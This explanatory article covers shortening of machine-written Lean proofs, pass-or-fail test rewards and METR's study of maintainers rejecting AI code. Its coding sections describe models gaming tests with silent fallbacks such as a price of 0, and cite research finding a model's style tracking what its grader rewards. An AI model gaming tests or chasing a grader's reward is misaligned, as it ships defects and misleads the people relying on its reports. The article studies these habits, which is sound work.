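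Suppose one of eight attempts produces a valid proof of 76 tokens, another produces a valid proof of 800 tokens, and six fail. The rewards are 0.93, 0.27 and six zeros, which average 0.15. Training then pushes towards the 76-token proof with a strength of 0.78, towards the 800-token proof with 0.12, and away from each failure with 0.15. A pass-or-fail reward would have treated the two valid proofs the same.

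### What shortening gains and loses

Repeated shortening cut the length of proofs by an average of 87% on miniF2F, 57% on PutnamBench (a set of university competition problems) and 49% on four of Seed-Prover's olympiad proofs. These averages count short and long proofs equally. The mean length fell from 334 tokens to 75 on miniF2F, but only from 1,468 to 811 on PutnamBench, because long proofs are harder for the model to change without making them invalid. On the olympiad proofs, the system shortened the proof of each lemma separately and kept every lemma's statement. The shortened proof of Problem 1 therefore still has all 80 of its lemmas and theorems, including any that a person would leave out.

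Reinforcement learning made single attempts better but also more alike. These are the average lengths on PutnamBench, starting from 1,359 tokens after the linter:

| Version of the model | One attempt | Best of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration | 1,328 | 1,161 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,303 | 1,258 |

With 32 attempts, the version trained by expert iteration shortens proofs by nearly 100 more tokens than the other version. Rewarding shorter proofs can therefore make a model's output less varied, much as rewarding correctness does. Gu and colleagues used the expert-iteration version for repeated shortening, where variety matters.

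Short proofs are useful for training models, even if nobody reads them. In a preliminary experiment, Gu and colleagues trained one copy of a model on original proofs, averaging 147 tokens, and another on shortened versions, averaging 85. The copy trained on the short proofs did 2% better on miniF2F.

Shortening also made 28% of proofs at least 1.5 times as fast to check. Among the olympiad proofs, the proof of Problem 5 became 1.8 times as fast to check and that of Problem 4 became 1.25 times as fast, while the speed of the other two barely changed.

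Some shortened proofs took much longer to check, though. One was a proof that two whole numbers m and n with greatest common divisor 8 and least common multiple 112 have a sum of at least 72. Its checking time rose from 4.9 seconds to 74.6. The original proof went through the values of m up to 71 and called `omega`, which ruled out 69 of them before the proof tried any values of n. The shorter version saved tokens by leaving out that call, but it then had to search all the pairs, up to 71 × 71 = 5,041 of them.

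When Gu and colleagues minimised Lean's measure of computation instead, these slowdowns disappeared on miniF2F. The proofs averaged 96 tokens rather than 75, so most of the reduction in length remained.

### Three proofs before and after

A Putnam problem from 1990 defines a sequence that starts 2, 3, 6 and continues by the rule

T(n + 3) = (n + 7)T(n + 2) − 4(n + 3)T(n + 1) + (4n + 4)T(n).

The task is to prove that T(n) = n! + 2ⁿ. The original machine proof has 320 tokens. It states the formula, then restates it twice, each time inside the proof of the previous statement, and finishes the main case with many simplification tactics. ProofOptimizer's version has 34 tokens. It uses induction, checking the three starting values and getting each later value from the rule that defines T. This is how a person would prove it, and it is clearer than the original.

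In another problem, x is a negative whole number, 24x leaves remainder 15 when divided by 1199, and the task is to show that x ≤ −449. The original proof tries all 448 values from −448 to −1, with a comment that explains this. The shortened proof is the single tactic `omega`, which takes 0.5 seconds to check instead of 2.5 but gives the reader no argument. A good argument would use the fact that 24 × 50 = 1200 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 1199, so multiplying by 50 undoes the multiplication by 24. Then x must leave the same remainder as 15 × 50 = 750, and the largest negative number that does is 750 − 1199 = −449. Neither proof contains this idea, but the longer one at least shows how it reaches the result.

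The most interesting pair is from the 2015 Putnam. A sequence starts 1, 2, and each later term is four times the previous one minus the one before that, which gives 1, 2, 7, 26, 97, 362, ... Part of the task is to show that 181 divides the term a(2015). The original proof, at 324 tokens, first shows that a(n + 10) + a(n) is always a multiple of 181. Since a(5) = 362 = 2 × 181, 181 also divides a(15), a(25) and so on up to a(2015). The shortened proof, at 82 tokens, uses induction to show directly that 181 divides every tenth term from a(5) onwards, with `omega` doing the arithmetic. It is tidier and easier to follow, but it leaves out the fact about a(n + 10) + a(n), which explains the pattern.

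A token count doesn't reflect this loss. It also excludes comments and counts a name of any length as one token, so replacing a clear name with `h₆` or deleting a helpful comment doesn't change the count.

*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) asked annotators to compare natural-language proofs for verbosity and, separately, for elegance. The instructions describe an elegant proof as one that uses a clever trick, a symmetry or a principled shortcut, and an inelegant one as brute force. A proof consisting only of `omega` is about as short as a proof can be, but it has none of these elegant features.

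### Other measures and other methods

Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026), in *ImProver 2*, let the user choose what to improve. The original ImProver prompted general-purpose models to rewrite proofs for a chosen goal. Its successor trains a small model on pairs of its own attempts, preferring the one that scores better. It has three measures, and each can reward changes that don't help a reader:

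| Measure | What scores better | A change that needn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Fewer tactics | Replacing explicit steps with one strong tactic |
| Dependencies | Fewer library theorems named in the proof | Letting `simp` find a theorem without naming it |
| Modularity | More separate subproofs | Splitting a simple proof into claims used once |

In one of the paper's examples, a one-line proof about two systems of modal logic cites a library theorem and uses automation to check the theorem's condition. The version optimised for modularity has two named claims, each used once, and the first only restates a special case of the library theorem. Aryal's measure of wasted space would give the modular version a worse score because of the same named claims that raise its modularity score. Ahuja and colleagues include safeguards against trivial splitting, but they call all three measures proxies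 that reviewers have not validated.

A more cautious method is to make small edits and restrict which ones are allowed. *LeanPolish* (Bourigault, 2026) describes a program that replaces tactics with shorter ones, deletes unused facts and merges repeated ones. Lean checks every result. A filter stops the program from replacing a specific tactic such as `norm_num` with the vaguer `simp`. It also protects steps that cite a theorem by name, unless they belong to a longer block. This rules out many of the edits that would hide an argument.

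One pass of LeanPolish removed 19.7% of the tokens from Goedel-Prover-V2's miniF2F proofs, and repeated passes removed 27.5%. On a sample of mathlib, one pass removed 0.27%. LeanPolish also found little to remove from some other AI provers' work, cutting 1.3% from AxiomProver's Putnam solutions and at most 0.5% from Aristotle's olympiad proofs. So the obvious waste comes from particular provers, not from machine-written proofs in general. Bourigault does not claim that the shorter proofs are easier to read.

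NanoProof retrains on its own pruned proofs, and it also prunes its finished proofs to make them more readable. Kripner and Straka also reward it for shallower proof trees, which is different from rewarding fewer steps. A proof that applies nine tactics in sequence has depth 9 and earns −9. A proof that splits the goal into two parts with one tactic, then applies four tactics in sequence to each part, also has nine tactics but has depth 5 and earns −5. The reward therefore favours dividing a problem up, but does not ensure that the parts are meaningful.

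Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-Refactor*, gave up on a single measure and copied how people tidy proofs. Their system works in four phases:

1. It picks out fragments of the proof that might be useful elsewhere and turns each into a separate theorem.
2. It groups similar fragments and designs more general lemmas to replace them.
3. It proves the new lemmas.
4. It rewrites the original proof to use them.

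The Proof-Refactor paper compares its system with Claude Code, which had its own refactoring instructions. A model judge scored the results on structure, lemma statements, tactics, reuse and readability. Proof-Refactor averaged 4.19 against 3.75 on 96 PutnamBench proofs, and 4.27 against 3.96 on 12 proofs from the 2025 Putnam. Its lead was largest on lemma statements. On the 2025 problems, Proof-Refactor cut the number of words by only 4.5%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Code, so the higher-rated proofs were longer. The judge chose the same winner as human reviewers on 75% of 28 problems, which is reasonable but not strong support for the result.

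A short proof can also be hard to maintain. Two proofs of the same theorem can differ in which versions of Lean they work in, as well as in length and checking time, so *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (2026) uses 60 tasks in which each rewritten proof must work in several specified versions.

### Why a shorter library can have longer proofs

Measuring one proof at a time misses most of the value of a good lemma. The principle of minimum description length, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, suggests a better way to count. It says that the best theory of some data is the one that minimises

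length of the theory + length of the data when described with the theory's help.

In a mathematical library, the definitions and general lemmas correspond to the theory, and the proofs that use them correspond to the data.

Suppose a theorem needs a fact that takes 40 tokens to prove on its own. A general lemma that covers it takes 90 tokens to state and prove, plus 5 each time a proof cites it. For this one theorem, using the lemma takes 95 tokens instead of 40. If ten theorems need similar facts, the separate proofs take 400 tokens and the lemma takes 90 + 10 × 5 = 140. The lemma saves tokens overall when three or more theorems use it. But a reward like ProofOptimizer's, applied to each theorem alone, would give the lemma 0 every time, because 95 is more than 40.

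The theorem about k consecutive numbers is a lemma of this kind. It proves more than a single proof about n³ − n needs, but it is worth having in a library.

LeanPolish applies the same principle inside single proofs. It merges similar facts into one general fact only if this saves more text than stating the general fact adds. Such merges made up just 0.8% of its edits. Naming repeated arguments also saved little within most of the proofs Aryal measured. If lemmas do shorten mathematics a great deal, then most of the saving must come from sharing them between proofs.

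A description is also only short for someone who can decode it. The one-word proof about 24x is complete for Lean, which can run `omega`, but a reader can't run `omega` mentally and needs the missing steps. Aryal's count of proof terms goes to the other extreme and includes every step that a tactic generates. A reader wants to skip the routine arithmetic but see that 24 × 50 = 1200, and neither count reflects that. A designer who wanted description length to track understanding would have to decide which tactics the intended reader can follow.

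### Tao's challenge

Length is a fairer measure when every step is small. Terence Tao's Equational Theories Project, launched in September 2024, studied which equations imply which others for an operation ◇ that combines two elements of a set. One implication starts from law 650,

x = x ◇ (y ◇ ((z ◇ x) ◇ y)),

and ends with law 448,

x = x ◇ (y ◇ (z ◇ (x ◇ z))).

Vampire, an automatic theorem prover, found a 62-step proof that every operation obeying law 650 also obeys law 448. An operation that always returns its first input, for example, obeys both laws. Vampire's proof was unintelligible, and Tao challenged the community to find an alternative by any means.

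Kondylidou, Blanchette and Heule (2026) answered with a program called Krympa, described in *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted*. Krympa first turns Vampire's proof by contradiction into a direct proof and treats each intermediate equation as a possible lemma. It then uses Vampire and another prover, Twee, to prove each lemma again in three ways: from law 650 alone, with earlier lemmas, and in a more general form with parts of the equation replaced by new variables. Finally, it splits the proof at various lemmas into up to three segments, looks for a shorter proof of each segment and keeps the best combination.

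The result has 20 steps, 13 from Twee and 7 from Vampire. Twee alone had needed 137 steps, so neither prover could have found the short proof working alone in its usual way. In a test on 1,431 other problems from the project, Krympa cut one proof from 151 steps to 10.

Each of the 20 steps rewrites an expression using an equation, so no step can hide a search through hundreds of cases, as one call to `omega` can. A patient reader could check the proof by hand, which is an improvement, but might still not understand why law 650 implies law 448.

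A longer proof may be easier to read. Kondylidou and colleagues consider Twee's proofs arguably more readable than Vampire's because they consist of lemmas and chains of equalities, but Twee's proof of this implication was more than twice as long as Vampire's.

### What mathematicians prefer

Instead of using a formula, a model could learn from people's choices between proofs. In August 2025, the survey *Thinking Machines* (2025) still described only a hypothetical model that would estimate a formal proof's elegance and guide training. Many collections of judged proofs focus on correctness. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) grades olympiad proofs, but not for readability, clarity or elegance. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) contains 250 pairs of formal proofs, but the worse proof in each pair has a deliberately inserted error.

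Valid formal proofs have been compared on a small scale. To evaluate a new system, *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) showed reviewers two anonymous Lean versions of propositions from Euclid and collected 381 preferences. Reviewers preferred the new system's proofs in 62.2% of overall comparisons, and in 73.2% when asked which better represented the textbook.

Mathlib's review history is a much larger source. When a reviewer sends back working code and later accepts a revision, the two versions form a natural pair. *MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) collected 3,687 such pairs and tested whether language models could tell which version reviewers had accepted. The best usable result was 52.5%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. *ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) selected 218 pairs with substantial differences and let newer models search the library. Those models picked the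 accepted version 63.5% to 80.8% of the time.

One of Caldwell's examples shows when reviewers like a shorter proof. The first version re-proved a result already in mathlib, and the accepted version replaced that work with one line citing the result. A one-line call to `omega` may be just as short, but readers can see from the accepted line which fact the proof relies on.

Project histories also record what people choose to remove. In *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026) replayed the histories of nine Lean projects and asked three AI agents to take the next step at each point. The human contributors had deleted 4,913 definitions, while the agents each deleted between 57 and 618. This may be partly because the agents concentrated on filling marked gaps in proofs, which rarely requires deleting anything.

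Researchers have trained models on mathlib's review decisions, but only to predict them. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained predictors on tens of thousands of mathlib pull requests, and on votes and awards from a mathematics question-and-answer site. They tested how well explicit criteria, which a program or a language model can score, reproduce these preferences. In mathematics, the criteria fell short of the full predictors by 8% to 26%, depending on the task. A good list of criteria could therefore capture most, but not all, of what the predictors learned about mathematicians' preferences.

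As of early December 2026, no published prover seems to have been trained with mathematicians' ratings or mathlib reviews as its reward. Xie and colleagues propose this as future work, as does Caldwell. The mathlib data are flawed for this purpose because contributors abandon some pull requests for reasons unrelated to quality, and the MathlibPR task omits the reviewers' comments, which might explain a rejection. Mathlib's reviewers also judge whether code suits a shared library, so a prover trained on their decisions might learn to cite existing lemmas and follow naming conventions without learning to write proofs that explain anything to a student.

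## Why does training on tests favour defensive and duplicated code?

Tests fail a program that crashes or breaks an old feature, but they check only the results someone thought to inspect. A model can therefore raise its pass rate by suppressing errors, or by copying shared code instead of editing it, even when this makes the program worse. Simple arithmetic supports this explanation, but researchers have barely tested it, and models wrote untidy code before training on tests became common.

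### An error turned into a price

Suppose an online shop needs a function that looks up an item's price in cents. A model might write:

```python
def get_price(db, item_id):
    try:
        row = db.query("SELECT price FROM items WHERE id = ?", item_id)
        return row[0]
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

The lines after `try` look up the price in the database. If something goes wrong, Python raises an exception, an error that stops the program unless some code catches it. Here `except Exception` catches almost any error, and the function returns 0.

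One test might buy an item and check only that the customer gets an order number. The code passes this test, and it would still pass if the model had misspelt the table's name and every lookup failed, because the guard (the `try` and `except` lines) catches the error. Without the guard, the misspelling would stop the program and the test would fail.

After release, the connection to the database drops for a minute, and the shop gives away whatever customers order during that time. A failed lookup returns the same price as an item that really is free, so the rest of the program treats them alike. Because nothing crashed, the owner may first notice the problem in the accounts. The unguarded function would have stopped those orders with an error message that pointed to the cause.

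Andrej Karpathy (2025), a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in an October post that language models are "mortally terrified of exceptions", even very unlikely ones. One reply described models that insert fake values, as in `get_price`, so that a function can never fail. Karpathy blamed reinforcement learning, but this was a well-informed guess, since he also wrote that he didn't know what the labs were doing during it.

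### Why catching the error pays

A toy model with invented numbers shows how pass-or-fail training can favour the guard. In the model, no test inspects the result of one path through the program, such as the price lookup. A solution would pass with probability a if no error struck on that path, and an error strikes there during the tests with probability q. These two events are independent in the model.

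- Without a guard, the error stops the program and fails the test, so the solution passes with probability a(1 − q).
- With a guard, the error becomes a made-up value that no test inspects, so the solution passes with probability a.

If a = 0.6 and q = 0.1, unguarded code passes with probability 0.54 and guarded code with probability 0.60. The difference is small, but it compounds, as in the earlier example about strong tactics. If half of the model's attempts are guarded at first and it repeatedly retrains on its accepted solutions, that share grows to about 74% after ten rounds.

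The size of the advantage depends on how often the tests check the result when an error occurs. If they check it in a share s of those cases, guarded code passes with probability a(1 − qs), which is 0.57 for s = 0.5. If they check it every time, the two styles tie at 0.54. Training favours the unguarded version only if someone writes a test that deliberately cuts the connection and requires an error, because without such a test a guard never lowers the reward.

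Tests of this kind seem to be rare. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,882 pull requests (proposed changes to a code project) by five AI coding agents, and could measure test coverage for 1,877 of them. In Python, no test ran 81.0% of the 1,356 lines of error-handling code. In Java, the share was 86.0%, but of only 43 lines. The untested share was lower for lines that assign a value to a variable, at 63.1% in Python and 16.1% in Java.

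This is good evidence that tests rarely penalise a bad fallback. It is weaker evidence that guards raise the pass rate, because a guard changes the outcome only if an error occurs during the tests. These pull requests also come from working projects, whose tests may differ from the ones developers use for training.

### When catching an error is right

Good code does catch some errors. If a product page shows recommendations from a separate service and that service is down, the page should load without them, and the code can return an empty list without misleading anyone. One criterion in *OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, is that code should handle expected failures "at the correct layer" and avoid swallowing unexpected ones. `get_price` swallows unexpected errors, and it is the wrong place to choose a fallback because the right response depends on whether the shop is displaying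 a page or charging a card.

Too little error handling is also a fault. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 papers on quality problems in AI-written code and their links to training data. Its opening example is a sign-up page that writes to a database without exception handling, which it labels a robustness defect. A reward that penalised every `try` would therefore make some programs worse. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends checking data where it enters the system, from users or outside services, and leaving out fallbacks for situations that can't happen.

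*The Coming Loop* (2026), an essay about coding agents, argues for going further in systems that depend on strict rules about their data. It complains that models respond to each failure with a local defence, when the right repair is to make the bad case impossible. For example, some items in the shop may have no price because somebody left the field blank. A model might return 0 for those as well. A better repair is to make the database refuse blank prices:

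```sql
CREATE TABLE items (
    id    INTEGER PRIMARY KEY,
    price INTEGER NOT NULL CHECK (price >= 0)
);
```

After this change, code that reads an existing item's price doesn't need to handle a blank one. According to the essay, models tend to keep writing code to handle such errors even after the errors have become impossible.

The approach has limits, because a table definition can't stop a connection from dropping. That error still has to reach code or a person able to deal with it. Changing the table is also riskier than adding a fallback, since every part of the program that stores an item must now supply a price. If one doesn't, an existing test may fail.

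### A helper copied instead of changed

The same risk can favour copying. Suppose the shop has a helper function that displays prices in dollars, and receipts now need other currencies:

```python
# Existing helper, used throughout the shop
def format_price(cents):
    return f"${cents / 100:.2f}"

# New helper, added for receipts
def format_receipt_price(cents, currency):
    return f"{currency}{cents / 100:.2f}"
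```

`format_price` turns 500 into $5.00 and the copy used for receipts can turn it into €5.00, so the tests pass. The model could instead have given `format_price` a currency setting, with dollars as the default, and used it for receipts too. If somebody later notices that refunds appear as "$-5.00" and corrects `format_price` to write "-$5.00", receipts will still show "€-5.00" until somebody finds the copy and corrects it too.

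Suppose a copy of the shared function passes with probability a, and editing the original has probability r of breaking an old test. The edit then passes with probability a(1 − r). With a = 0.6 and r = 0.1, the edit again passes with probability 0.54 and the copy with probability 0.60. The risk r grows with the number of old tests that depend on the function. If there are 20 and each has an independent 0.5% chance of breaking, then r = 1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.095. So the more thoroughly a project tests a shared function, the more training on tests favours copying it. Thoroughly tested functions are often the most widely used, which makes them among the worst to duplicate.

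This argument applies only to functions that need a change. If an existing function already does the job, calling it is probably safer than writing it again. A model that duplicates it may not have found it. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* tells the model to search for existing code before adding a new helper, which would address that cause.

*More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source Python project, for duplicated logic. The researchers used a code model to turn each function into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the function does. They then compared each new function with the functions already in the project, excluding any that had merely been moved or renamed. Each pull request's score was the highest similarity between any of its new functions and an existing one, where 1 is a perfect match. The average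 score was 0.287 for AI agents and 0.153 for people.

The difference is statistically significant, but neither average is close to 1, so the averages don't show how many functions were real duplicates. The result also comes from one project, which may not be typical. In a wider sample of 3,858 pull requests, agents and people added almost the same number of lines per changed file, so counting lines would not reveal the difference.

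Huang and colleagues note that human programmers also duplicate code, often by copying and pasting, which produces nearly identical text that ordinary tools can detect. They expect language models to rewrite the same logic in different words, which makes the duplication harder to find. Reviewers may not notice it either, since their comments on the agents' work were, if anything, less negative than their comments on other people's work.

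Some duplication is better than a bad shared function. Suppose receipts must also handle yen, which have no cents, and show the tax on each item. If the shop adds a setting to `format_price` for each, most code that calls the function will never use them, and every change for receipts could break prices elsewhere. Two short functions would be easier to maintain. Anthropic's guide reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to add unnecessary abstractions, and suggests telling them not to create helpers for one-time operations. A reward that penalised all repetition could strengthen this tendency.

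### A case that nobody tested

The shop also shows each product's average rating:

```python
def average_rating(ratings):
    return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)
```

Suppose a function averages a product's ratings, and a test supplies the ratings 4 and 5 and expects 4.5. The function passes, but it divides by zero when a new product has no reviews, and the product's page crashes. If no test includes an empty list, code that handles one earns no reward. If that extra code has even a 1% chance of breaking something the tests do check, it lowers the probability of passing from 0.60 to 0.594.

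A pass-or-fail reward can encourage a model both to guard against unlikely errors and to overlook an ordinary case like this. A guard helps if the error might otherwise fail a test, but handling an untested input correctly doesn't affect the reward. A made-up default wouldn't be a good fix here, since a rating of 0 would make every new product look terrible.

Whether the omission is a bug depends on what the program is supposed to do. If the shop calls the function only for products that have reviews, the code is fine and an extra check would be clutter. If nobody has decided what to show for a new product, the omission is poor style, and the author should at least state the assumption. But if every product page is supposed to load, the crash is a bug, even if all the tests pass. The default of 0 in `get_price` is a bug as well as bad style, even if nobody wrote down the requirement, because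 no shop wants to give its stock away when the database fails.

Hidden tests can expose such omissions. In *ProjDevBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole programs, every agent failed hidden tests for a bookstore system. The paper attributes the failures to edge cases such as empty strings and file read or write errors. It also finds that agents handled explicit error paths but not exceptions that arise during normal operation.

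Training on incomplete tests can reinforce these omissions. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that a test suite that accepts a wrong program will accept it every time, so the model is rewarded whenever it repeats the mistake. These errors are systematic, unlike the random noise that training can tolerate.

### How far is reinforcement learning to blame?

Language models wrote untidy code before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards was widely used. In *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code*, Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2025) had four early models write Java programs for tasks from textbooks and a question site for programmers. They counted code smells, which are patterns that often make a program harder to maintain, such as very long functions. On average, the models' code had 63% more smells than the reference solutions, ranging from 42% for Falcon to 85% for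 Codex. The increase was larger for more complex tasks. However, the reference solutions were textbook answers and highly rated replies, so they were probably tidier than most working code.

Models can learn these patterns from human code. In an experiment described by Paul and colleagues, Xue and colleagues removed about 92% of the code smells from a Python training set and fine-tuned two models on the result. Smells in the models' own code fell by 80% and 83%. This is strong evidence that training data matters, at least for problems that an automatic tool can detect.

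The habits also vary between AI systems. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by five commercial agents with 4,027 by people working on the same projects over the same period. On several measures of code quality and maintenance, the agents differed more from each other than from the people. Using AI therefore does not inevitably produce poor code, and the details of training may matter a good deal.

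Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the link with reinforcement learning in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in its reinforcement learning and without safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents about coding style. In one set, OpenAI's automatic grader prefers code that catches errors and returns a fallback, while users prefer code that fails at once. The other set reverses these preferences. If a model's code follows the grader's supposed preference in both cases, its style depends on what it believes will earn a reward.

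The researchers measured this as a difference in log-odds. Suppose a model writes defensive code in 80% of attempts after training on the first set and in 50% after training on the second. The difference is ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.5/0.5) ≈ 1.39 in the grader's favour. In the real experiment, the average difference grew during reinforcement learning in every comparison between the grader and another party. It changed much less in comparisons without the grader, such as users against OpenAI's leadership. The growth was clear on short Python tasks, but the evidence was mixed on a set of programming exercises that the model solved as an agent.

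These averages cover three choices: whether to code defensively, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and which of two ways to build a list. The experiment is good evidence that o3's coding style came to depend more on its beliefs about the grader, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning made o3's code more defensive. Højmark and colleagues treat all three choices as neutral matters of style. That is fair when defensive code falls back to a sensible value, but not when it falls back to a price of 0.

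The finding suggests another way the habit could arise. A model that has learned that graders penalise crashes might add guards everywhere, even where no test would trigger an error. This could explain guards against extremely unlikely errors better than the toy model can, because in the toy model a guard raises the pass rate only from 0.5994 to 0.6 when q is 0.001.

Rewarding success may also fail to remove a defensive habit, whatever caused it. *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026) studies agents that run more tests and checks than a task needs, a habit in how they work rather than in the code they write. Their over-defensive runs succeeded as often as their other runs, so a reward for success couldn't discourage the extra steps. Training on pairs of choices from the points where the habit begins worked better and cut the median run from 143 seconds to 90. Similarly,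 a guard in the code that no test triggers doesn't affect the outcome.

These habits seem to have survived extensive reinforcement learning, since OpenAI's recommended prompt for its Codex models forbids broad `try` blocks and "success-shaped fallbacks". The 0 that `get_price` returns is one such fallback. Instructions like these may help, but not reliably. Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code*, had three models repair real software problems and found that prompts asking for better security, maintainability or efficiency had inconsistent effects.

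Nobody seems to have published the experiment that would settle the question. Researchers would count the made-up defaults in a model's code before and after training it on ordinary tests, then repeat the training with tests that deliberately trigger errors and require the program to report them. If the toy model is right, made-up defaults should become more common in the first run and less common in the second.

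## How much passing code would a project's maintainers accept?

Before a change enters an open-source project, a maintainer usually reads it and decides whether to merge it. Maintainers turn down working code if it is hard to read, ignores the project's conventions or repeats a function that already exists. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers to judge AI-written code, they accepted much less of it than had passed the tests. Part of that gap came from code that didn't work, so the share that was correct but poor is smaller than the gap.

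### METR's blind review

METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) uses tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real code repairs. GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, had already attempted them. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation builder Sphinx, and one from the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

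The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests and either accepted each one or asked for revisions. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and did not tell the maintainers who or what wrote each one. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes.

To correct for strict or inconsistent reviewing, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, 68%, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. METR counted code that failed the tests as rejected, which seems fair because in a small check the tests failed a valid change on only 1 of 27 tasks.

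After the correction, acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below test pass rates, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The average raw acceptance rate, m, can be calculated from these two gaps. The correction divides m by 0.68, which raises it by about 0.47m. That rise equals 34.9 − 24.2 = 10.7 points, so m is about 23%.

| | Passed the tests | Accepted | Accepted, after the correction |
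|---|---|---|---|
| Human changes | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| AI changes, average | about 58% | about 23% | about 34% |

Maintainers therefore accepted about 40% (23/58) of the AI changes that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones. The corrected rejection rate for passing AI code was still about 42%, which METR describes as roughly half.

The average gap of 24.2 points is real, but its size is less certain than the standard error implies, because the standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%. A sample of 47 changes is compatible with a true rate from about 54% to 80%, which would put the average gap between roughly 15 and 30 points.

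The correction also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change. Suppose they accept 68% of good changes and 10% of bad ones. A raw rate of 34% then means that about 41% of the model's changes are good, since 0.68 × 0.41 + 0.10 × 0.59 ≈ 0.34. The correction would give 50%, so it may overstate how many of the models' changes are good.

### Broken code and poor code

Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the change didn't solve the problem, broke other code, or was of poor quality, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. Only a rejection for quality alone indicates correct but poor code. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR attributes "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. Better tests could have caught those. Breaking other code was rarely the reason,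 as Simon Ritter of the software company Azul points out in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026).

The mix of faults differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more code that passed and didn't work. They accepted Claude Opus 4's code hardly more often than 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of its attempts passed the tests and fell short only on quality, while 3.7 Sonnet's had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's improvement was mainly in code quality.

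The maintainers judged GPT-5's code to be substantially poorer than the Claude models' code. Yet GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as Opus 4, with 61 passing changes to Opus 4's 60.

METR also estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was about 50 minutes if passing the tests counted as success and 8 minutes if a maintainer had to accept the code. These estimates are rough because most tasks in the benchmark are short.

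The evidence on progress is weaker. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than pass rates (standard error 5.5). Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), which is no evidence of a difference. Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* showed that a flat line predicts the acceptance rates better than METR's rising one, and concluded that models had not improved at programming for over a year. Five models are too few to support that conclusion, and acceptance rates don't show the shift from code that fails its tests to code that passes but is poor.

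### A harder set of tasks

An earlier study, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The model's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its pull requests by hand and judged that none was ready to merge.

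They looked for five kinds of fault:

| Fault | Among 11 that failed the tests | Among 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Too few tests of its own | 10 | 4 |
| Missing or inadequate documentation | 8 of the 9 that needed it | 3 |
| Formatting or type errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 7 | 2 |

Apart from faults in the main function, faults were about as common in code that passed the tests as in code that failed. Four passing examples are far too few to establish a rate, but nothing in them suggests that passing code has better documentation or style.

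In one passing example, the model wrote a function that extracts part of a string and counts an emoji made of several symbols as one character. The library already had a function for counting such characters, but the model wrote its own. It also added type checks that METR considered redundant. It set the character count to the number of breaks between characters plus one, then checked whether the count was zero, which it could never be. The function worked exactly like the human version, but METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix the pull request. The average estimate for all four passing examples was 26 minutes, a third of the time the developers had needed to do such tasks from scratch.

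The August and March results can't be compared directly, although zero out of 15 looks much worse than the March result. The human solutions averaged over 500 changed lines in the August study and about 17 in March. The August reviewers were METR's own staff, who knew that an AI had written the code and had no human changes to calibrate against. They also counted missing tests as a fault, whereas METR told the maintainers in March to ignore missing tests. Counting missing tests doesn't explain the whole difference, because every pull request in August had at least three of the five faults.

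### What a single attempt leaves out

In both studies the model submitted its code once and got no feedback. The human changes in the March study were final versions, often revised after a reviewer asked for corrections. METR therefore doesn't claim the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems.

Other limits are harder to weigh. The maintainers had no automated project checks, although METR told them that the code had passed tests. They might also have recognised a human change that their project had merged years earlier, which would raise the human acceptance rate and make the models look worse by comparison. But METR helped the models by deleting stray debugging files and ignoring missing tests.

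The age of the models matters most for anyone asking about AI in late 2026, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more than a year old. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) already suggested that newer models speed up software developers, whereas early-2025 models had slowed experienced developers down. The March study is good evidence that more code passes tests than maintainers would accept, but weak evidence of how much of current models' code they would accept.

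### Agents in real projects

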